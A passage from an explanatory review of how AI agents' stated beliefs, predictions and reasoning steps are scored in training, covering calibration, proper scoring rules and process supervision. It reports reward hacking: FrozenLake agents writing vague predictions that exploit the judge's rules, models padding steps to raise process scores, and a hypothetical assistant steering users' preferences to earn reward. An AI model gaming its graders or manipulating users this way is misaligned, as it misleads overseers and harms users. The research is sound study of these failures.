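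Other results suggest that some of the gain has little to do with claims. When the researchers added turn-level credit to agents that reasoned freely, success rose from 0.39 to 0.62 in one setting and stayed at 0.43 in another. Most of the 0.06 gain also came from Sokoban, where the effect depended on the model. The two changes together raised success there from 0.63 to 0.92 for a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, but only from 0.36 to 0.39 for a 2-billion-parameter model from another family.

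### Exact claims and empty ones

A short program can check every number in a claim with a fixed format, such as "player (4, 2), box (3, 2), target (2, 4)". But when Wang and colleagues tried this format on Sokoban, success roughly halved, from 0.57 for an agent that wrote nothing to 0.28. Agents that used plain language reached 0.61, and those that drew the board in symbols reached 0.49.

This is probably because the model could not read exact coordinates from a picture and then had to plan from its own wrong numbers. For the robot arm, where the prompt already listed the objects' coordinates, the fixed format did slightly better than plain language (0.94 against 0.91). The agent could copy those numbers and only had to match them to the objects, so a high score for the coordinates it states is weaker evidence that it can see.

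Plain language is also easier to get right because it is less specific. "The box is above the player", for example, is true of many boards. The judge's instructions make it even easier to pass, because they require only one relation between two things, as long as the directions given are correct. In Sokoban, the judge is also instructed to pass any prediction once the box is on the target, so a prediction on the winning turn can be wrong and still pass.

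Agents exploited such gaps in the judge's rules. In FrozenLake, where a picture of a gift marks the goal, agents late in training wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" for many different boards, including some where the player was still far from it. This sentence predicts success without describing how the board will change. It is often true for an agent that usually reaches the goal, and the judge's rules accept any prediction once the player is there. Turn-level credit made the problem worse because it made agents better at finding whatever the judge rewarded.

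As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had a language model convert each claim into a list of objects and relations, which a program then compared with the true list. The resulting F1 score falls when the agent states something false or leaves something out. They also recorded the agent's most frequent sentences and subtracted 0.1 points whenever it repeated one with an F1 below 0.7. This removes some of the judge's discretion, though a language model still has to interpret each claim.

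Agents can repeat the same wording without cheating. Late in training, Sokoban agents wrote "The player is below the box, and the box is below the target", which was specific and true of that board. Early in training, their descriptions were more varied and often wrong. To tell a useful formula from an empty one, a reviewer can change the board and see whether the sentence changes with it.

### Learning to predict what an action will do

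Predictions have a practical advantage over descriptions, because the record of what happened next serves as the label. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, trained a small language model purely to predict. In their text games, the model receives the state of the world as a structured list, together with an action, and writes the next state. It first learned from a larger model's answers. Then it practised with a reward of 1 if the whole prediction was right and 0 otherwise, or with a reward tailored to the structure of the games. These are its accuracies on 2,954 test cases:

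| Training | Nothing changes | Something changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Reward for an exact match | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| Tailored reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

Overall accuracy nearly doubled, but almost nine-tenths of the gain came from cases in which the action changed nothing. When the action did change something, the best version was still wrong two times out of three. An agent mostly needs predictions for these cases, so the overall figure overstates how useful the model is.

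In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the model to predict which items on a web page would change after a click. They used F1 as the reward, which gives no credit for unchanged items, and the score rose from 49.9% to 65.1%. They then built the model into a web agent. A larger language model proposed several actions, the trained model predicted the result of each, and the larger model scored those results so that the agent could take the action with the highest score. The better predictions raised success on web tasks from 12.1% to 14.3%, a much smaller gain than the one in F1.

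Computer programs provide the most exact ground truth. *CWM* (2025), from a team at Meta, describes a language model with 32 billion parameters that learned to predict what each line of a Python program does. If a variable called "total" is 3 and the next line adds 4 to it, the model should write that "total" is now 7. The team ran more than 120 million functions and recorded the local variables after every line, so the Python interpreter produced the labels. On CruxEval Output, a test of predicting what short functions return, the model scored 94.3%.

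The recordings ignore global variables and effects outside the program, so a model could state every local variable correctly and still not report that the code deletes a file. The team also had another language model retell millions of these recordings in ordinary prose, and discarded the retellings whose final output was wrong. That filter can let through a retelling with a mistake in the middle if its final output is correct.

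*CWM* also gives an example of how an agent might use such predictions. The model writes a solution to a programming problem, makes up test inputs, predicts the outputs and compares them with what the program returns. A mismatch shows, before the code is used, that either the program or the model's understanding of it is wrong.

### From better predictions to better actions

The web agent used separate models to predict and to act. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a single model for both. The model acts in an environment, and the researchers record each action and what followed. They train the model to predict those outcomes, then train it on the task itself. They test this method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and on τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests.

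Training only on prediction, with no reward for completing tasks, raised success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. A control trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting reached 15.1%, so most of the gain came from learning to predict. When task training followed prediction training, the model reached 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for task training alone. On τ²-Bench, the same comparison gave 43.7% and 38.0%. This is better evidence than the VAGEN scores that learning what actions do can improve an agent's choices, because the control shows that formatting explains little of the gain.

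In the same experiments, success depended heavily on how predictions were scored. The 32.6% success rate came from a reward that converted the meaning of the prediction and the real outcome into lists of numbers and gave 1 point if the lists were close enough. When a large language model judged the match with a yes or no, success was 14.5%. When it could give partial marks, success fell to 3.6%, far below that of the untrained model. The judge sometimes rewarded answers that exploited its weaknesses. However, numerical closeness is a looser standard than truth, because two sentences that differ only in whether the mug is on the table or in the sink may well count as close.

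This kind of training uses predictions as practice, but the model need not write any when it acts later. It may make better choices because of the training and still give reviewers no claims to check.

### Claims about imagined views

Some questions about space are hard to answer from one picture, such as what would be on your left if you walked to the window and turned round. A video model can generate the missing view, but many generated views are useless or wrong, and something has to select among them. Jha, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning Through Test-Time Scaling*, did this with small claims tied to single frames. No training is involved. A model that handles images and text writes several claims about each generated frame, for example "the red cube moved behind the sphere". A second call to such a model marks every claim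 as supported, contradicted or undecidable, and gives its confidence. The frame's score is

(share of claims supported) × (average confidence)

If three of four claims are supported and the average confidence is 0.8, the frame scores 0.6. The highest-scoring frames go to the model that answers the question.

On 150 questions about real photographs, the model answered 41.3% correctly without any generated views. With views chosen by this method, it answered 65.3% to 72.7% correctly, depending on how many views were kept. Views chosen at random gave 63.3% to 66.0%, so most of the improvement came from having extra views at all. This method's best result beat the best random result by ten questions. When the imagined movements were two steps long, the highest score came from an older method that asks a model how helpful the views are. On a harder set of questions, no selection method improved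 results consistently, and Jha and colleagues suspect that the generated views lacked the necessary detail.

"Verified" here means that the second model has checked the claim against a generated frame, which is itself a prediction. If the video model generates a chair that isn't in the room, the claim "there is a chair on the left" matches the frame but is false of the room. The check can detect a description that doesn't match the frame, but not an error in the frame itself, because it has no ground-truth data to compare the frame with.

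### Agents with a simulator they don't use well

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with access to a perfect simulator. On four of the VAGEN tasks (all but the redrawing of pictures), an agent could try any action in an exact copy of the environment and see the result before deciding what to do for real. Because the simulator's predictions were always correct, any failure had to come from how the agent used them.

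Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator than without it, one did the same, and two improved by 0.02 or less. The models differed widely in how often they used it. One Llama model used the simulator in more than 99% of cases, and its average success fell from 0.35 to 0.27. GPT-5 used it in 21% of cases, and never on questions about images, where the simulator was a video model. The simulator did help in some cases. For example, GPT-5's score on FrozenLake rose from 0.77 to 0.89. But when Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before every action, average performance fell on all four tasks.

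Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Others misread the simulation results. On the image questions, many used the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made, and a vague request could produce a picture that fitted the wrong guess. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several alternatives and comparing them. They also found that agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, though harder puzzles probably cause both more calls and more failures.

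These agents had instructions and examples but no training in when to simulate. The models are also more than a year old, so their usage rates are weak evidence about newer models. The experiment does show that giving an agent a true prediction can fail to improve its decision, or can make it worse.

### Right choices from wrong predictions

An agent that compares predicted outcomes can also choose the right action from wrong predictions, because it only needs to rank the best action first. Suppose the car at the junction can brake, which would leave it 2 m behind the cyclist, or coast, which would hit him. Its world model predicts a gap of 6 m for braking and 1 m for coasting. Both predictions are badly wrong, but the car correctly brakes because braking has the larger predicted gap.

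Despite such errors, the agent will choose the best action if no predicted value is off by more than ε and the best action is better than the next best by more than 2ε. The junction example doesn't meet this condition, because one prediction is off by 4 m and the actual difference between the actions is about 2 m. The car still chose well because the larger error happened to favour braking. If the model had been right about braking but had predicted a gap of 3 m for coasting, that one error would have caused a crash.

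Success is therefore a poor test of an agent's predictions. Their average accuracy is also a poor guide to its decisions, because errors matter most where two actions are nearly equal in value or one of them is dangerous, and such cases may be a small part of any test set. The log of a real drive doesn't help much either, because it can reveal the error about braking but not the one about coasting, and the choice depended on both predictions.

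In VAGEN, a wrong prediction can be harmless because the agent may have settled on an answer before writing the prediction. Its reasoning comes first and usually names the intended moves. On the next turn, the agent receives a new picture and describes the board again, so it can recover from a false prediction without ever having relied on it. Altering the prediction before the agent writes its answer would show whether the prediction influences the answer.

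## How should a model state and be scored on what it is unsure of?

An agent has to find a red cylinder hidden under one of four cups. It lifts cup 1, which hides a green cylinder, and cup 3, which is empty. The red cylinder is now equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show what can go wrong when training compares an agent's claims with the hidden truth.

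Suppose a judge who can see under the cups scores an agent by the share of its claims that are true. An agent that writes "Possible: cups 2, 4" scores one half every time. An agent that writes "Possible: cup 4" scores 1 if the cylinder is there and 0 if it isn't, so it also averages one half. Reporting uncertainty honestly therefore scores no better on average than guessing, and whenever a guess is right, training makes the agent more likely to guess again. VAGEN's reward for claims has the same weakness, because it compares them with the true state.

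The alternative is to score claims against the evidence. After two lifts, the cylinder could still be under cup 2 or cup 4, so "cups 2, 4" is exactly right. The claim "cup 4" is wrong and deserves a low score, even if the cylinder turns out to be there.

### Scores that favour honest probabilities

A judge who knows only the truth can still encourage honesty by asking for probabilities and choosing the right formula. A scoring rule is proper if an agent gets its best average score by stating the true probabilities. Let *q* be the stated probability that the cylinder is under cup 4, and let *y* be 1 if it is there and 0 if it isn't. Two common proper rules, written so that higher is better, are

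log score = log *q* if *y* = 1, and log(1 − *q*) if *y* = 0

Brier score = −(*q* − *y*)²

With the cylinder equally likely to be under either cup, they give these scores:

| Stated chance of cup 4 | Log score if right | Log score if wrong | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.78 | −0.29 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −2.31 | −0.49 |

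A confident guess scores higher than an honest probability when it is right, but far lower when it is wrong. Under the Brier score, honest probabilities score best on average. If the true probability is *p* and the agent states *q*, the expected score is −*p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)². The agent has no control over the first term, and the second is zero, its best value, when *q* equals *p*.

The two rules treat extreme errors differently. An agent that states 100% for the wrong cup gets a log score of minus infinity, while its Brier score cannot fall below −1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, show why this matters when training also rewards correct answers. The usual reward for a language model is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess costs nothing. They had the model state its confidence as well and added the Brier score:

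reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the model honestly states its chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². It therefore still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

With the log score, however, the agent would do better by giving an answer it knew to be false. Naming cup 4 with an honest 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. Naming cup 1, which the agent has already seen to be wrong, with 0% confidence would score 0.

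Damani and colleagues tested their reward on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The error was 0.37 after training with the usual reward and 0.03 after training with the Brier score added, at nearly the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the errors were 0.46 and 0.21, so the improvement only partly carried over to new tasks.

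When a model outputs probabilities directly, a small change to the usual reward has a similar effect. The model picks an option at random according to its probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the option is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option. If the model put 99% on cup 4 and picks it, it earns 0.01 when right and −0.99 when wrong, so training lowers the 99% until it reaches 50%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that the average training step is exactly half the step the Brier score would give.

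### Learning from outcomes alone

Proper scores need only the eventual outcome, so they also work where nobody can compute the right probability. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a language model to forecast news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. They gave the model only articles published before a cutoff date and took the outcome from later articles.

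Training with either the log or the Brier score as the reward reduced the average squared error on 965 new questions from 0.186 to 0.165. Calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the log score and 0.057 with the Brier score. A rule that concentrates on probabilities near 50% did worse, with a calibration error of 0.095. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so it is weak evidence for small differences such as the one between log and Brier.

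A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who gave every question that probability would have been perfectly calibrated, with a squared error of 0.204. The trained model had a lower error, 0.165, so it could distinguish likely events from unlikely ones to some extent.

### Certainty words and a separate policy

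An agent exploring a house is unsure of many things at once. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to keep a list of claims about the world and another to choose actions. Each claim states a single fact and has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. When the agent was in a pantry with a closed door, for example, the agent's location was labelled confirmed, the south exit possible and the cookbook's location unknown. After the agent opened the door, the exit's label changed to confirmed.

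After each action, the belief model reads the goal, its previous list and the new observation, and writes an updated list. The policy then reads the goal, the new list and the same observation, but not the history of the game, so its input stays about the same length even over 100 steps. The policy can use a key seen ten rooms ago only if the list includes it. But the policy also gets information about the current room directly from the observation, so a claim about that room may have no effect.

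The policy's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. The belief model's reward has five parts:

reward = format × (tracking + correctness + variety + success) / 4

The format score is zero if the list breaks the required structure, and this cancels the other scores. Tracking is the share of newly observed facts that the list includes, multiplied by the share of its claims that are not out of date. A list that includes three of four new facts and has one outdated claim out of ten scores 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. For correctness, a larger language model compares the claims with the game's true state. A true claim scores 1 if its label is suitable and 0.5 if its label is badly chosen, and a false claim scores 0. Variety is highest when the list uses all seven labels equally often. Success gives credit for winning, with less credit to later lists.

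These rules reward honest doubt poorly. A false claim scores 0 whether the agent labels it "confirmed" or "doubtful", even though "doubtful" is the right label. The judge has access to the true state but not the agent's history, so its score cannot distinguish a justified "confirmed" from a lucky one. Sin and colleagues similarly object that when two answers are equally likely, this judge rewards a claim that names only the true one. Separately, if the agent has just seen everything it lists, it should label every claim "confirmed", but the variety term is then zero.

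### What the labels contributed

Singh and colleagues trained the system on one type of text game and tested it on three: quests, treasure hunts and cooking. The table gives the average percentage of games won by models with 3 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| System | 3 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to act from the history | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Only "confirmed" and "unknown" as labels | 68.3 | 65.3 |
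| Belief model rewarded only for success | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| Belief model left untrained during play | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Plain summary instead of labelled claims | 39.4 | 45.3 |

The seven labels helped, especially with the larger model. The plain summary did worst, but much of its shortfall probably came from the lack of joint training, since labelled claims also did badly when the belief model stayed fixed.

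The evidence for scoring claims against the truth is mixed. Removing only the tracking and correctness terms lowered the larger model's average from 79.3% to 75.3%. Its success on quests, the type used in training, dropped from 88% to 72%, but its success on cooking rose from 69% to 82%. All these comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show whether changing one claim would change what the agent does.

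To measure calibration, Singh and colleagues gave each label a probability, such as 1 for "confirmed", 0.5 for "possible" and 0 for "unknown". Over an episode, the average squared error fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while the share of confirmed claims rose from 21% to 52%. Both errors are worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every claim a probability of 50%, although Singh and colleagues describe the error as staying below 0.25, which they treat as the level expected from chance.

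Part of the problem is that the formula converts "unknown", which means the agent has no evidence, into certainty that the claim is false. Early in the episodes, 68% of the claims labelled "unknown" were true. The "confirmed" label was much more reliable, since at least 95% of those claims were true. By these figures, the squared error for claims not labelled "confirmed" was about 0.5 at the start and no lower at the end. The larger share of confirmed claims can therefore account for the whole improvement. The agent had seen more of the house but had not necessarily become better at judging what it hadn't seen.

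### Computing what the evidence supports

Even a well-calibrated agent has to learn when to look further. In principle, rewarding the final answer teaches this, since an agent that lifts one more cup can always be right, while one that guesses is right half the time. In practice, agents often fail to learn it. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that question a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. Training on the final result raised their score from 41 to 61, but it also made them depend less on the patient's replies. Replacing every reply with "Unknown" lowered the untrained agent's score by 10.75 points and the trained agent's by only 5.5.

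Zou and colleagues explain this as a trap. A good question earns credit only if the agent uses the reply, and the agent learns to use replies only if its questions produce informative ones. An agent that is weak at both skills therefore learns neither from the final result.

Sin and colleagues avoid this by scoring each action against the evidence available at that moment, a method they call reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs. The simulator that runs the game can list every possible hidden answer and work out what the agent would observe in each case. It can then use Bayes' rule to update the prior (how likely each answer was before the game) and compute the exact posterior, which is the belief state the agent should hold. In these games, an answer either fits an observation or it doesn't, so the simulator only has to remove those that don't fit. After two lifts, cups 2 and 4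 remain, each with probability one half.

A program that Sin and colleagues call the teacher then assigns a value to each possible action. The value of an answer is the log of its chance of being right, minus a small amount for time. The value of lifting a cup is the average value of the situations that could result. For the cups and similar tasks, the teacher looks two steps ahead.

Naming a cup now is worth log 0.5, or −0.69. Lifting cup 2 or cup 4 settles the question and costs only one more turn, a deduction of 0.02, so it is better by 0.67. The teacher turns this difference into a probability of answering now:

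1 / (1 + e^(0.67 / 0.1)) ≈ 0.0012

The 0.1 sets how strongly the teacher prefers the better option. The teacher splits the 0.0012 between the two cups, so "cup 4" gets a probability of 0.0006. The agent's reward is the log of the teacher's probability for its action, so naming cup 4 earns about −7.4, even if the cylinder is under it, while lifting either remaining cup earns about 0.

During training, the agent writes several alternative turns from the same point in a game. Each turn contains reasoning, a belief line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4", and an action. Training makes the turns with higher rewards more likely. The belief line is not used to calculate the reward, but the update applies to the whole text of the turn, so it trains the line as well.

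### Better decisions without consistently better beliefs

Sin and colleagues trained three models that take images and text, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks from HiddenGames, which includes the cups, Minesweeper and other puzzles with hidden answers. They also tested the models on Pro-Worlds, where the agent sees a large picture through a small movable window, and on RoboQuest, a set of robot tasks in simulated kitchens. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers or completed tasks.

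| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no stated belief | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| None, belief stated before each action | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 |
| Reward for the final answer (GRPO) | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| Final answer, plus a judge who compares beliefs with the truth | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| Actions scored against the exact posterior | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |

The posterior reward beat the truth-based judge in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The improvement on RoboQuest is the most notable, because no exact posterior exists there and none of its tasks appeared in training. The habit of gathering more evidence before answering carried over to those tasks.

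The most important result is that, after training, models less often gave a final answer on turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own belief line still listed several answers. Untrained models did so on 3% to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the task. After training, the range was 0.1% to 2.2%.

The beliefs did not become consistently more accurate. On HiddenGames, the share of lines that named exactly the remaining answers fell slightly for two models, from 47% to 41% and from 48% to 46%. It rose from 48% to 60% for the third, mainly because that model wrote fewer unreadable lines. On Pro-Worlds, the share fell for all three. But the trained agents' lines were exact more often than the untrained agents' in situations that both reached while several answers remained. The trained agents also spent more time in later, harder situations, which lowered their overall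 share of exact lines.

Sin and colleagues split the gain in accuracy into the part that came from having more evidence and the part that came from using the same evidence better. On the five HiddenGames tasks that end with an answer, accuracy rose by 18.1 points. Answering with more evidence added 26.7 points, while lower accuracy at the same level of evidence subtracted 8.5. In one game, a trained agent correctly ruled out three cups and then lifted the fourth, which hid the orange cylinder it was looking for. It stopped at the right time but misread the colour as yellow, wrote "Possible: 5" and gave the wrong answer.

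### Whether the agent acts on its line

Sin and colleagues conclude that the trained agent acts on its own belief. The best support comes from turns on the three tabletop tasks where the evidence had settled the answer but the line still listed several. Trained agents kept looking, as the line implied, on 76% to 99% of these turns, compared with 6% to 47% for untrained agents.

This is still a correlation. Misreading a colour may cause an agent both to write the wrong line and to choose the wrong action, even if the line has no influence on the action. The agreement does help a person watching the agent predict whether it is about to answer. To find out whether the line affects the action, someone would have to change "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4" before the agent chooses.

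Rewarding the line directly didn't help. One difficulty is that a log score for a list of possibilities favours lists that are too long. If three of 16 answers remain, the exact list scores −1.10 and "all" scores −2.77, while a list that leaves out all three gets the penalty of −50. An unsure agent is therefore safest writing "all". To counter this, Sin and colleagues added a penalty for including answers that the evidence had ruled out, and scored the line mainly by the action it implied.

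With this extra reward, one of the 4-billion-parameter models wrote exact lines on 57% of HiddenGames turns, up from 39%. Its accuracy there hardly changed (35.9% against 35.3%), and on RoboQuest it fell from 55.5% to 45.8%. The agent now relied too much on its line. When the line named one answer, the agent gave a final answer 98% of the time if the evidence agreed and 95% of the time if several answers were still possible. Without the extra reward, the figures were 83% and 44%, so the agent more often held off answering when its line was wrong.

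### When no simulator can list the possibilities

The action reward can also make agents too cautious. In the cups example, answering too early lowers the reward by about 7.4, while an unnecessary extra step lowers it by only 0.2. In Minesweeper, the trained agents often kept going until the game ended, even though their steps rarely brought useful evidence. The share of HiddenGames episodes that ended without an answer rose from 7% to 19%.

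A list of possible answers also omits their relative likelihood. An agent would write "cups 2, 4" for both an even split and a 90-to-10 split, though it might reasonably keep looking in the first case and answer in the second. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to give each possible answer its own confidence and scores each with a Brier score. An agent trained this way could write "cup 2: 90%, cup 4: 10%".

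The main limit is that this method requires an exact posterior. To compute it, Sin and colleagues need a simulator with a known prior and known rules for what each action reveals. Even a six-by-six Minesweeper board with six mines has 1,947,792 possible arrangements, and nobody can list every possible state of a real street. For tasks with unknown rules, researchers would have to estimate the posterior, and any errors in the estimate would carry over into the reward.

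Suppose engineers want a car to state the chance that a child is standing behind a parked van. A simulator can compute this exactly for simulated streets, but the answer depends on how often its designers placed children behind vans. If they did so too rarely, training will reward the car for being too confident on real streets that no child is there.

Outcomes on the road provide a check that does not depend on the simulator. Once the car has passed the van, its cameras may show whether a child was there, and engineers can apply a proper scoring rule to the probability the car stated. But if only one van in 10,000 hides a child, they would need records from well over 100,000 vans to reliably distinguish that rate from one in 20,000.

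## What do factored cognition and process supervision add?

If a self-driving car outputs the probability that a child is standing behind a van, engineers can score that claim once the car has passed. The claim "Stopping after 13 m is the right decision" is harder to score because it mixes facts about the road with judgements about risk and comfort. Engineers can break such a claim into smaller questions and check the answers one at a time.

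Factored cognition is the research organisation Ought's name for any method that divides hard reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question, but she can give up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, who also have 15 minutes each. With their help she can answer harder questions than she could alone. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the second layer adds 10,000 more, which raises the question of which problems would still be out of reach. A progress report by Ought (2018) adds that people who "don't know the big picture" should be able to supervise each task.

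Factored cognition is central to iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's approach to AI alignment. People carry out small tasks, a model learns to imitate them, and many calls to that model are then combined to work on questions too large for a single call.

### The junction as a tree of questions

At the junction, the software proposes a path that stops the car after 13 m, 2 m behind the cyclist. Whether the car should take this path depends on four questions, which split into twelve smaller ones:

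| Question | Smaller question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Must the car stop? | Is the light red? | Signal's log |
| | Does that light control this lane? | Map |
| | Is the stop line 18 m ahead? | Map |
| How much road is free? | Is there a cyclist ahead in the lane? | Annotated image |
| | Is he 15 m away? | Annotated position |
| | Is he standing still? | Sensor log |
| | Will he stay there while the car brakes? | Later observation |
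| Can the car stop in time? | Is it travelling at 30 km/h? | Speed log |
| | Will braking at 2.7 m/s² stop it within 13 m? | Later observation |
| Is this stop acceptable? | Is 2 m enough room behind a cyclist? | Judgement |
| | Is the braking gentle enough? | Judgement |
| | Is anything important missing from this list? | Judgement |

Ground data can settle nine of the twelve, although two of those only after the car has braked. A reviewer who knows nothing about the rest of the scene can still compare the stop line's position with a map.

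Splitting the question further can reduce the part that needs judgement. "Is 2 m enough room?" depends partly on how often waiting cyclists roll back by more than 2 m, which records from other junctions could show. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The case for supervising the process

Process supervision rewards the steps of a solution, while outcome supervision rewards only its result. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process supervision in a 2022 essay for Ought, partly because some tasks have no usable outcome. Nobody can train a model on policy effects that will take thirty years to appear, but people can judge today whether each step of the policy analysis makes sense.

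Their other reason is safety. For a system trained to score well on an outcome measure, corrupting the measure may eventually become easier than doing the task. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction, which could get more reward by steering people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead reward each action on its merits, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes that this idea is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The AI learns to get approval for its current step from an overseer who considers the step's long-term effects.

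In Ought's essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun also warn against trusting the names of a system's parts. MuZero, a program that plays chess and Go, contains a network that takes a state and an action and outputs the next state, as a world model would. But training adjusts all of MuZero's networks together to find good moves, so the "states" need not correspond to anything a person would recognise on the board. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect this problem to be general, because engineers who start with meaningful parts can almost always improve a chosen metric by tuning the whole system for it, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. The leaky "red light" value in a jointly trained concept bottleneck is a small example.

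A drawback of process supervision is that someone must know what a good step looks like. Uesato and colleagues point out that a computer can optimise a chip's layout using only measurements such as its area and power consumption, whereas judging each design step takes an expert.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues also ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process training, using a language model with 70 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems. For outcome training, the model saw five worked examples, wrote many solutions, and learned from those with the right final answer. For process training, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. People then checked the steps in a sample of solutions that had reached the right answer.

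| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| On final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human-written steps | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two versions were about equally good at getting answers, but the outcome-trained one more often got them by faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12. The size of the difference between the versions is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. When a step counted as wrong only if both raters objected, 7.9% of the outcome-trained version's correct answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with 4.8% for the other version. When one objection was enough, the shares were 31.7% and 18.0%.

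Faulty steps became rarer when another model chose among the 96 solutions. A process reward model learns to score each step, here from human labels, while an outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right. When choosing among solutions by the model that had imitated people, the process reward model left a wrong step in 3.5% of right answers, compared with 4.4% for the outcome reward model. The final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the process reward model and 14.8% with the outcome reward model. Wrong steps were still more common in solutions by the model trained on final answers, appearing in 12.4% of its right answers even when an outcome reward model chose among them.

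The outcome reward model agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They caution that this result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In the junction example, a wrong step can easily lead to the right action, since a car that mistakes the light for green will still stop for the cyclist.

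Process labels made more difference to the answers on harder problems. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps in solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. Choosing from 1,860 GPT-4 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model.

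### What process reward models learn to score

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to label steps automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common method, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step. The step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer.

Such a score measures whether a step is promising, which can differ from whether it is true. Suppose the step is "the light is green", and the car then stops for the cyclist in all eight continuations. The step gets a perfect score whether or not the light is green. Liu and colleagues therefore label a step's value separately from its correctness, and a reviewer who wants true claims needs the correctness labels.

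According to one account of the field, process reward models are usually better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions, but whether they help as a training reward is still disputed. Models in training have learned to raise their scores by adding correct but unnecessary steps, and in one experiment, training on process scores alone collapsed. One remedy bases a solution's reward mainly on its worst step, so that extra steps don't raise it. Another counts the process score only if the final answer is right. Process reward models also transfer poorly between subjects. One trained on maths did reasonably well on physics and chemistry but much worse on psychology and history.

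Some researchers want to replace the learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model can be gamed like any other learned scorer. It argues for rules that a program can apply to each step, so that the step is "checked rather than predicted". *LeanPRM* (2026) uses a mechanical check only for the step labels, which come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. It then uses those labels to train a model that judges proofs in ordinary language, so the judge is still learned and can be wrong.

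*SymDiag* (2026) raises a different complaint, that these models typically output a score without evidence others can check. Two people with the same map can use it to settle a dispute over "stop line 18 m ahead", but not one over a score of 0.8.

### A step that looks right and a claim that is true

In process supervision, a grader judges whether a step looks right, whereas claim checking tests whether a statement matches the world. The two results rarely differ in a maths problem, because the problem supplies the facts, but they can easily differ when the statement is about a road that the grader cannot see.

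Suppose the car's software writes, "The cyclist is 15 m ahead and the car needs 13 m to stop, so it will stop behind him." A grader who reads this will approve it, since the conclusion follows. But if the cyclist is really 9 m ahead, the car is about to hit him, and comparing the claim with his annotated position will show that it is false.

Suppose the model writes, "A cyclist has stopped ahead, so the light must be red." The light is red, so the claim passes a check against the traffic signal's log. A careful grader should still reject the step, because cyclists also stop to look at their phones. Training that rewarded only the true conclusion would reinforce this inference, which fails when a cyclist stops at a green light.

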